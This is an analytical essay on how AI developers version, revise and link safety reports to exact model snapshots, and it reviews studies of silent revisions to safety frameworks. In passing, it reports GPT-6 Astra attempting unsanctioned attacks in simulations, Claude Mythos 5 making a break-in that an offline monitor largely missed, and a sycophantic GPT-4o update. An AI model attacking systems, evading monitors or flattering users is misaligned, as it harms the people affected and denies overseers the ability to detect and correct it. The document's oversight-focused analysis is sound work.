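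| Old and new estimates | 18% (13% to 23%) at release and 34% (27% to 41%) now, against a threshold of 30% |
| Safeguards changed | Tighter limits on automated hacking requests, with the date they took effect, or "none" |
| Conclusions that still stand | Results that the new setup doesn't affect, such as tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests in ordinary chat |

The last item needs the most care. An agent setup that nearly doubles a model's hacking score might also improve its performance on biology tasks, and a developer that hasn't checked can't say that its biology results still stand. The developer should list separately the conclusions it has retested, those the new evidence can't affect, and those now in doubt.

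An addendum should show the old estimate next to the new one. If it gave only the new estimate of 34%, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had learned a little or had been badly wrong. The same rule should apply to risk ratings given in words. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February and "low" in August. Part of that change could come from newer models and part from new evidence about older models, and an addendum should cover only the new evidence.

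### Who can trigger an addendum, and how quickly

The developer will usually be the first to learn of new evidence, because it has the test results and usage records, but others should also be able to start the addendum process. On 28 September, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Outside reviewers don't always have the independence this role needs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could find weak arguments but had little chance of discovering new facts. Anthropic could also veto the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The stated terms for METR's November review of the research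 section were better. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to METR's findings.

A workable rule would let regulators and qualified evaluators submit evidence about a named model snapshot, with enough detail for the developer to repeat the test. The developer would then have a fixed period, perhaps 15 business days, to publish either an addendum or its reasons for rejecting the evidence. It would not have to respond to claims made outside this process, such as screenshots posted online.

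The events of 2026 suggest two deadlines, an early one for disclosing an incident and a later one for explaining it. UK AISI disclosed its incident seven days after detecting it but needed 87 days to publish a full analysis. Anthropic published a revised explanation 41 days after its first. A single deadline of a week would have produced a confident but mistaken account of the cause, and a single deadline of three months would have left readers with no warning.

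Developers could publish a first notice within seven days that gives the facts and names the conclusions now in doubt, without stating a cause. The full addendum could follow within 60 or 90 days. Both periods should start when a tester records the result or a security team detects the incident. If they started when executives agreed that the evidence was important, a slow internal debate would extend the deadline.

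### Delays for safety, and the incentive not to look

Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. If a new setup makes a model much better at hacking, a detailed description would help attackers before the developer had strengthened its filters. The developer should still send the full account immediately to the regulator and anyone who has been harmed. In the public notice, it can say that the hacking results are out of date and that details will follow.

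Any delay should have a limit, such as 90 days, that only the regulator can extend. Otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing addendum for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix. The developer can permanently withhold the details of the method, such as the agent's code, because readers have far more need for the new score and a general description. A delay is harder to justify for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

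The harder problem is that a duty to report discoveries discourages developers from looking for them. A developer that stops testing on release day will never find that its model scores 34%, and its report will look accurate until someone else checks. Companies sometimes search voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. But Anthropic began under unusual public pressure, and published its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed one of its own.

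Regulators can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests as well as addenda. They could require developers to retest each widely used model every six months with the best elicitation methods then available, and to report the result even if nothing had changed. Avoiding tests would be riskier if evaluators had their own access to the models, because they might find what the developer hadn't looked for. Regulators should also penalize developers for hiding or delaying results, but they shouldn't fine a developer that promptly publishes a higher risk estimate merely because its first estimate was too low.

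The early-warning rule also helps, because it gives developers a reason to run more tasks. If a model's true rate is 25%, a 200-task test will probably trigger a false alarm. With 1,000 tasks and a score of 25%, the interval runs from about 22% to 28%, and the developer owes no addendum.

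## Linking a report to an exact model version

Naming the tested snapshot in an addendum helps readers only if they can tell whether they are using the same one. Suppose a report gives a refusal rate of 97% on requests for help with cyberattacks, and a bank wants to rely on that figure. The bank needs the identifier of the snapshot that the developer tested, and has to check that its own software requests that identifier. It also needs some assurance that the provider actually serves that snapshot, with a system prompt and filters like those in the test. If any of these is missing, the 97% may be accurate for the tested system but not for the one the bank uses.

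Makers of ordinary software solved most of this problem long ago. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the public record of a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program, and that a published version doesn't change. The paper calls a safety claim "bound" if later readers can recover the system it describes, and "unbound" if they can't. An unbound claim may be true, but nobody can check it. If a researcher repeats the developer's test and gets 80% instead of 97%, the original figure may have been wrong, the researcher may have used a different method, or the model may have changed.

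In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Officials therefore couldn't compare the two versions in tests to see whether the fix had worked.

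### Where the chain breaks

Many reports name only a model family. Abraham and Bucknall's worked example is OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Those are labels for deployments that changed over time. OpenAI's programming interface (API) offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor who queries one can't tell whether it produced the published scores, because OpenAI didn't include a line in the card stating which snapshot it tested.

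Even in a precise report, an alias does not by itself identify the model version, because the developer can point it to a new model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the name deepseek-chat, some of them close together. A researcher who tested deepseek-chat on 24 September 2025 was using V3.1-Terminus, but five days later the same name led to V3.2-Exp. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July.

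A model name that includes a version number can still refer to different models over time. DeepSeek retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash in July 2026, then retired it in September and temporarily routed the name to its successor, V4.1 Flash. On CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, DeepSeek reported 76.7 for the July version and 88.1 for the successor. Customers who hadn't changed their code were therefore switched to a model that scored about 11 points higher, though the test conditions may have differed.

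The chatbot and the API may also run different systems. DeepSeek's July update changed the API but not the company's app or website. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to the latest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the alias in June, August and October 2026, but none of the three entries identifies the new snapshot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, with a nearly final system prompt. The weights were identical, but the failure rate was about eleven times higher through the API. Anthropic graded the answers strictly and ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so neither figure describes what customers get. Even so, a regulator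 who tested only the chatbot would overestimate the safety of the model that other companies build on.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To find out how common these breaks are, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, model retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They also scored seven services that host models, using four additional questions.

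One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified each score, but didn't score the companies independently. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18, while xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot and could earn only 35 points, so Cohere's percentage is slightly higher than OpenAI's. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, so its score may reflect limited access as well as poor disclosure.

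The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company does | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
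| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind its safety results | 1 of 9, in part |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the numbers. The main problem is that readers have no way to connect those numbers to the model they are using. Anthropic came closest to providing one. It uses fixed identifiers for its recent models, and its Opus 4.7 card states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. But a customer who requests Opus 4.7 by its identifier still has to trust Anthropic that the same system is answering.

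With only one rater, the difference between scores of 15 and 18 doesn't mean much. The zeros are more reliable because of the search for counterexamples, but they aren't equally important. A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, and if each version is dated, readers can work out which one applied. Being unable to confirm which model is running is a much bigger problem, because every published safety score depends on it.

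Hosting services can introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of the seven hosts assessed, only Together AI disclosed how far it compresses each model's weights. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses. Customers of either host can't assume that the results in OpenAI's report apply to the version they use.

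Outsiders could try to repeat the safety tests, but six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere, one of the two highest scorers, prohibits it explicitly. The other five forbid certain competitive uses in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking.

### Results from snapshots that customers never use

Naming the released snapshot on the cover of a report isn't enough, because developers test many versions of a model during training. These include "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. Someone who sees only the results with safeguards will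 underestimate what a thief with the weights could do, while someone who sees only the results without them will overestimate the danger from an ordinary user.

Some published scores are the highest from several snapshots of a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic had reported some dangerous capabilities of Opus 4.7 this way, including results from versions with safeguards removed. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it makes the result hard to reproduce. If three snapshots score 41%, 47% and 44%, and the company releases the last one, the report will give 47%. An outsider who gets 44% with the released model can't tell whether the company has changed the model.

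Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card states, in its summary of catastrophic risk findings, that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but doesn't specify which ones. The earlier snapshot probably gave a better picture of the model's abilities because it refused less. But a regulator checking a particular score wouldn't know which snapshot to ask for.

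Developers should therefore include a table that gives the snapshot for each result. For this card, it might begin like this:

| Result | Snapshot tested | Prompt, tools and safeguards | Could customers use this combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology design tasks: 0.81 and 0.87 | The final one or an earlier helpful-only one; Anthropic should specify | To be filled in by Anthropic | Only if it was the final one |
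| Biology experts' rating of the model's help: median of 2 out of 4 | Generally the earlier helpful-only one | Extended thinking, web search and research tools | No |
| Harmless responses: 94.67% | Final | No system prompt; production safeguards off | No, because customers also get the production safeguards |
| Harmless responses: 99.53% | Final | Nearly final claude.ai prompt; production safeguards off | No, for the same reason |
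| Outside attempts to get help with cyberattacks: no universal jailbreak found | Final, by the card's general rule | Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards on | Yes, at launch |

A real table would give the exact API identifier for each released snapshot and an internal label for each unreleased one. Outsiders couldn't request the unreleased versions, but they could see which results came from the same version, and a regulator could use its label to demand access. A developer that reports the highest score from several snapshots should also report the released snapshot's score next to it. None of this requires new tests, because a company that keeps proper records already knows which version it tested.

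### Fixed identifiers and a public map of aliases

The simplest remedy is to give an identifier that always refers to the same snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software built on language models, includes reliance on a moving alias. It recommends requesting a fixed version and recording the identifier with the results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) gives similar advice to security researchers, and also accepts a commit ID or the date of access to specify a snapshot.

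Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its system between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra under "Snapshots", and says that snapshots let customers lock in a specific version. That name may well refer to a fixed version, but customers would have more reason to trust that it does if OpenAI said so explicitly.

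A developer can keep model identifiers fixed and still deliver repairs automatically. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired the models' understanding of images. It kept both names and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. With strictly fixed names alone, every customer would have had to switch to a new name to get the repair. OpenAI could have avoided this by releasing the repaired version under a new identifier and offering an alias that led to it. Customers who preferred automatic repairs could then use the alias, while those who needed a stable system could test the repair first. Urgent security fixes are a reasonable exception, provided the company logs them.

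Aliases are useful as long as customers know which snapshot each one points to. An archived page of Anthropic's documentation, *The next generation of Claude Models*, lists each alias beside its snapshot and says that the company typically moves an alias within a week of a new release. A list like this should also keep its old entries, because someone reading a test from last year needs to know which snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of the test. DeepSeek's dated log is a good example, because readers can use it to work out which release was behind deepseek-chat on almost any day.

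### What a content hash proves

A fixed identifier does not guarantee that a model is unchanged, because a provider could replace the weights and keep the name. A content hash, a short string that software calculates from the contents of a file, makes such a substitution detectable. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a different one.

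Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results and request the same version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found, and argue that it lets an evaluator verify that the two versions are identical to the last bit. That seems slightly too strong, because an evaluator who uses the model remotely sees only the hash that Replicate reports and has to trust Replicate to run the matching files. People who download an open-weight model can calculate the hash of their own copy.

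Customers can't check the hash of a closed model, because they never see the weights. Including the hash in the safety report would still be useful, because an inspector with access to the company's servers could calculate the hash of the weights in use and compare it with the published one. If the two differed, the inspector would know that these weights weren't the ones the company had tested. Publishing the hash wouldn't help competitors, because they can't work out the weights from it.

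A matching hash doesn't prove that the system behaves as it did in the test. System prompts, filters and routing lie outside the weights, so Fable 5.1's two very different failure rates would go with the same hash. Anthropic warns customers that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's identifier and weights stay fixed. A mismatch can also mislead, because compressing a model changes its hash but may hardly change its behaviour.

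A company could instead calculate one hash for the whole system, including the prompt, filters and routing rules. OpenAI's experience with a similar code suggests that this would confuse readers. Some of its API responses carry a "system fingerprint", which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account to six model names, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

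The researchers found between 37 and 223 different codes for each model name. Even the most stable one, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13, had 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses. A change of server hardware might be enough to alter the code, so these counts don't show that the models' behaviour kept changing. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the code covers, so readers can't tell from a new code whether the model has a new server or a weaker safety filter. OpenAI now marks the feature as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

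It would be better for a report to list the parts of the system separately, with a hash for the weights and a version number for each prompt, filter and set of routing rules. If only the filter's number changed, readers would know that the model was the same and that the results of the filter tests were in doubt. The company wouldn't have to publish the filter itself.

Proving which system produced a particular answer is harder. Ristea and Mavroudis describe attestation, in which a provider runs the model inside secure hardware that signs each answer. The signature is tied to the exact weights and configuration, and outsiders can check it without seeing either. Large-scale use would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI providers don't yet have. Attestation also wouldn't stop a provider from cheating if it controlled the whole attestation system.

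Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help by sending a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers over time. One tool, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight prompts. Small changes within one model are harder to detect, and a provider that recognised the prompts could train the new version to answer them like the old one. Some methods also need the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra. For now, unannounced inspections that check the weights in use against a published hash look like the most practical check on closed models. Inspectors would also need to examine the system prompts and filters.

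### A changelog that leads to the report

A model changelog can tie this information together for ordinary readers, and eight of the nine companies in the scorecard already have one. But Abraham and Bucknall found that companies record launches and prices much more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Component triggers, which oblige a provider to log changes to prompts, filters and tools, would fill some of these gaps. Each entry should also link to the safety report in force and list any findings that the change puts in doubt.

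OpenAI's entry for its September image fix already contains much of the necessary information. With two more lines, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and models | 25 September 2026; gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna |
| Where it applies | The API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| Change | Fixed a bug in image encoding that had impaired image understanding |
| Report in force (proposed) | The title and edition of the safety report for these models |
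| Findings in doubt (proposed) | Any results from tests that used images and ran with the bug present |

The last line matters because, if OpenAI's safety tests ran with the bug, the models' scores on dangerous tasks that involve images or operating a computer may be too low. If the tests ran without the bug, OpenAI could write "none" and customers would know it had checked.

Each report should also list the model identifiers it covers. Providers could send the report's edition number with every API response, next to the model name that many already return. Customers could then find the right report without searching, though they would still have to trust the provider.

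Giving each flaw an ID number would help customers who use a model through another company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Hazard ID", modelled on the numbers that identify security flaws in ordinary software. If a developer fixed a flaw and listed its number in the changelog, customers who use the model through Amazon could ask whether Amazon's copy had the same fix. Hosts would also need changelogs for the filters and compression they add, and for models they keep after the developer stops offering them. Cohere retired one of its models from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon served it for another 338 days, until August 2026.

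Few customers will read all these entries, so companies should also publish them in a format that software can process. Only two of the nine did so when Abraham and Bucknall checked. The bank that relied on a 97% refusal rate could then receive an automatic warning when its provider changed the filter that rate depended on.

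## Living documents, fixed editions and changelogs

Developers revise safety reports after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had changed the text on three days by the end of the month. It corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, removed a plot "to reduce confusion", and added appendices on two more models and a line of always-on agents. A copy saved on launch day would therefore have differed from the web page in October, even though both had the same title.

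OpenAI treated the card as a living document. With fixed editions, the developer would never alter a published text and would issue every revision as a new edition.

Suppose the bank relied on a 97% refusal rate, and three months later the developer retests the same snapshot with better jailbreaks and gets 91%. On a living page, 91% replaces 97%. New customers see the more accurate figure, but the bank can no longer show why it chose the model, and a regulator can't check what the developer claimed at release. With fixed editions, the bank and the regulator can still find the 97% figure, but a new customer might follow an old link to the first edition and never learn that there is a second.

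Developers also benefit from a permanent record. A company accused of a reckless release would want to prove what its tests showed at the time, and a page it has since edited is poor evidence of that.

Later reports can't fill gaps in the record of how a model performed at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for older models from recent snapshots of those models, so these scores may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Someone who used this card to look up GPT-5.5's launch performance could get figures for a different snapshot.

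### Proposals for reports that change with the system

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers keep a living document for systems they continue to update after deployment. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a score for each and learns to do whatever scores well. A Reward Report records what the developer wants the system to optimise, how the developer measures success and whom the system affects. After deployment, the developer monitors the system's behaviour, including feedback loops in which users' reactions to the system shape its training. The report's maintenance section sets a review schedule, lists events that would require an earlier review, and includes a changelog of updates and lessons learned.

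A Reward Report would have suited the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI added user ratings to the training as a new source of reward, which a Reward Report should record, so the change would have prompted a revision before anyone had measured any sycophancy. Staff would have had to write down what the ratings were supposed to encourage and how they might go wrong, though they might still have missed the problem. Reward Reports are less useful for dangerous abilities, which a model can have regardless of what its developer rewarded.

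Dynamic safety cases deal with those abilities more directly. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in other industries typically write one before deployment and seldom update it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars. The method links claims in the argument to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits.

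Suppose a developer's case on cyberattacks depends partly on the claim that its filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests. The indicator is the block rate in a weekly test. If the rate falls to 93%, software flags the claim about the filters and the main claim that depends on it. Staff then decide whether to repair the filters, find other evidence or give up the main claim. The EU Code also requires companies to list such conditions, but it doesn't require them to use software to monitor them.

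A dynamic safety case is only as reliable as the measurements behind its indicators. Part of Anthropic's offline monitor missed nearly everything Claude Mythos 5 did in its most serious break-in, so a safety case that relied on the monitor's alarm rate would have shown no problem. Developers would still need outside testers and scheduled reviews to find the problems that none of their indicators measure.

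### Major and minor changes in "Blueprints of Trust"

*Blueprints of Trust* contains a worked example of how a living report can keep its own history. Sidhpurwala and colleagues imagine a public health chatbot whose users trick it into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a guardrail, adds an instruction to the system prompt and publishes a new edition of the card, which has this history:

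| Edition | Date | Label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 February 2025 | Major | First public release |
| 1.2 | 15 June 2025 | Minor | Adjusted the model to answer faster, with no effect on safety components |
| 1.3 | 23 July 2025 | Minor | Strengthened guardrails against medical disinformation framed as pop-culture questions |

The entry for edition 1.3 also gives the hazard's ID number and lists the three parts of the card that changed. This is better than most real changelogs, because a reader of edition 1.2 could go straight to the new passages.

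The invented example has no edition 1.1, probably because of an oversight. If a real card had the same gap, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had skipped a number or removed an edition. A complete history would account for every number, including any the developer never used.

A bigger problem is that *Blueprints of Trust* doesn't define "major" and "minor" revisions, and its example gives a speed adjustment and a fix for dangerous medical advice the same label. Under a better rule, a revision would be major if it changed a finding, removed evidence or extended the report to another model or product, and minor if it only corrected spelling or clarified wording. Edition 1.3 would then be major, because the developer added a newly discovered hazard to the card.

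Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect some engineers to regard this upkeep as an obstacle to fast work, so they propose automating it. Software would collect model names, guardrail settings and test results each time the developer builds a release. It would then check that nothing was missing, sign the card and publish it in forms that both people and programs can read. A company could also block a launch automatically if the card listed a hazard with no information about how the company was dealing with it.

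Automation would work well for the factual parts of a card, but it can't decide whether an argument that a risk is acceptable still holds, and that argument is the most important part of a frontier safety report. An automatically updated card could carry today's date even though its reasoning is six months old. Each main argument should therefore show when a person last reviewed it.

### OpenAI's hub and its revised cards

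OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a living page of test results launched in May 2025, covered whether models produced forbidden content, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made factual errors, and whether they put the developer's instructions before the user's. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explained that system cards described safety only at launch, whereas the hub was supposed to provide ongoing updates.

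The hub was useful for comparing OpenAI's models but couldn't have replaced their system cards. Its four subjects didn't include a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and OpenAI described the page as a snapshot of a subset of its tests. OpenAI also planned to replace tests that had become too easy to show differences between models. That is sensible, but unless the page keeps the old results, readers lose part of the record each time a test changes.

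By late November 2026 OpenAI was publishing its system cards on a different site, *Deployment safety*. The front page lists system cards, separate addenda and dated updates, such as the 29 October update for GPT-6 Luna. It doesn't mention the older hub, so visitors can't tell from it whether OpenAI still maintains the hub or has replaced it.

The new site uses both designs. An addendum leaves the original text unchanged, while the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are living documents. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI marked a passage about automated attacks on the model "Added August 3, 2026", so readers can see which text is new without comparing two copies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists "Change log" first in its contents.

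The quality of the Astra changelog varies. One entry clearly explains that OpenAI expanded the stated limitations of its alignment tests because an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. The HealthBench entry attributes the correction to a misconfigured test but omits both the old and new scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the model did better or worse than OpenAI first reported, or by how much. The missing plot may well have been confusing, but only someone with a copy of the earlier text can judge.

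If OpenAI numbered its editions and used the rule for major changes suggested above, the card's first month would look like this:

| Edition | Date | Why it would be major |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 September 2026 | First publication |
| 2.0 | 9 September 2026 | OpenAI removed a plot of results |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2026 | OpenAI changed the HealthBench scores and added two models |
| 4.0 | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI added a new product |

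A researcher who cited "the GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026)" could mean any of these four texts.

### The EU rule and what the public sees

Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories that update a Model Report to include a changelog describing how and why the report changed, with a version number and the date. That is enough to prevent the confusion over the Astra card, at least for the AI Office. The Office receives each edition, so it can also compare them to check whether the changelog left anything out.

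The public can't track changes to a Model Report, because it sees at most a summary and the Code doesn't require signatories to publish the changelog. A company could replace an important finding and explain the change fully to the AI Office while the public summary stayed the same.

California's SB 53 makes more of the original text public but does not require a changelog for it. Large developers must justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but not edits to their transparency reports. In both places, how much the public learns about a revised report depends mostly on what the developer chooses to explain.

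### How much developers leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how completely developers explain revisions to their safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their models and say how they will do so and act on the results. Zhu collected every public edition from the twelve developers that published such frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive editions from seven of them.

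Zhu first determined whether each commitment had changed materially. A change counted if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, how much the company would disclose or what would happen as a result. Rewording with the same force didn't count. Zhu then placed each change in one of three categories, based only on the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

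| Category | What the company's account tells readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed and in which direction | Meta's changelog said that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | The commitment or topic, but not the direction or substance | Microsoft moved reviews of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" |
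| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation |

Zhu calculates two "silent revision rates" for a revision with *A* announced changes, *P* partly announced changes and *S* silent ones, where the total is *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*. The strict rate is (*S* + *P*)/*M*, which treats a vague mention as silence. The lenient rate is *S*/*M*.

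Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, of which it announces 9, partly announces 5 and doesn't mention 6. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 11/20, or 55%. The lenient rate counts only the changes the company didn't mention, which gives 6/20, or 30%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the share of changes that were partly announced, so that readers know roughly where to look but not what changed.

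Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight pairs for which companies had published an account. Companies announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) was therefore 64%, and the share not mentioned at all (the lenient rate) was 30%. Google DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 had the lowest strict rate, 48%, and Microsoft's had the highest, 86%.

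The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu therefore leaves them out of both rates. These four pairs contain another 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%, so leaving them out makes the industry look somewhat better than it is.

### Why quiet weakenings matter

Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of material changes across the twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A company may have good reasons to drop a promise it can't keep. But under the strict rate, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

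The difference almost disappears under the lenient rate, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. So companies were about equally likely to mention the general subject of either kind of change, but less likely to be clear about the direction when they had loosened something than when they had tightened it. For example, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research by removing "e.g. 2x" from its definition of how much AI progress would have to accelerate, and by replacing a stated baseline period with "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

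Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended to hide the changes. The people who write an announcement may simply be keener on the new measures than on the ones they replaced, but readers get the same misleading impression either way.

Developers replaced nine files without issuing a new edition, keeping the same address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two edits to a single Meta file were material. In one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from a statement of which models its framework covered, so models that only equalled the existing frontier were no longer covered. Because both texts were labelled version 1.1, two readers could have quoted that version accurately and still disagreed about whether Meta's promises applied to a particular model.

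### How far to trust the figures

The study excludes system cards and Model Reports, so the 64% isn't an estimate of silent changes in frontier safety reports. A company may be embarrassed to loosen the promises in a framework. It might be more or less open about correcting a test score in a report, which consists mainly of findings. Someone could apply Zhu's method to system cards if they had copies of the earlier editions.

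The coding also depended heavily on AI. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, other runs and models repeated all or part of the work, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result, although the early corrections mostly moved changes out of the "silent" category, which made companies look better.

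Zhu's corrections to the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore much safer to conclude that companies fail to identify most changes clearly than to quote an exact figure for the share of changes they don't mention at all.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose that one of the silent changes in the 20-change example affected three tests, and a second coder counted each test separately. There would then be 22 changes, 8 of them silent, and the strict rate would rise from 55% to 59% even though the company had published the same text. When Zhu grouped the real changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even then, in about half of the revised sections, companies had not clearly announced any of the changes.

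### Justifications, lists and marked-up comparisons

A company can explain a revision in several ways, and it can easily follow one rule without giving readers the information another rule would require. Suppose a developer changes "the model refused 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks" to "the model refused most requests for help with cyberattacks".

| Form | What the developer might publish | What readers learn |
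|---|---|---|
| Justification | "We simplified our cyber results to make them easier to understand" | A reason, but not that a figure has gone |
| Itemised list | "Removed the 97% refusal rate; the finding is now less specific" | The change and its direction, provided the developer lists it |
| Marked-up comparison, or redline | "97% of" crossed out and "most" inserted | The exact edit, but not whether it matters |

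Zhu argues that California and the EU should require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California's SB 53 instead requires a justification for a modified framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog saying how and why a framework changed, which a company could satisfy with a sentence about a whole group of commitments. The argument also applies to the EU's rule for Model Reports, which uses the same "how and why" language.

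A long explanation can still leave changes unclear. Anthropic's account of its move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was more than 14,000 words long but didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. In it, the company explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

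The evidence that lists work better than prose is weaker than Zhu's recommendation might suggest. Companies that published itemised changelogs still failed to identify 61% of changes clearly, compared with 70% for companies that wrote prose, and with only eight pairs that gap could easily be due to chance. Rates tended to be lower when a company listed more items, but eight pairs are too few to establish that pattern either. None of these companies published the complete list Zhu proposes, so the study can't show how well one would work in practice.

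The best evidence supports redlines. Anthropic published one for its change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Zhu traced all 61 commitments across the two versions. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries failed to identify two of them clearly. Six of the redline's 15 marked passages were editorial. A careful reader could review all 15 in a few minutes, though the marks didn't make the direction of two of the five material changes clear.

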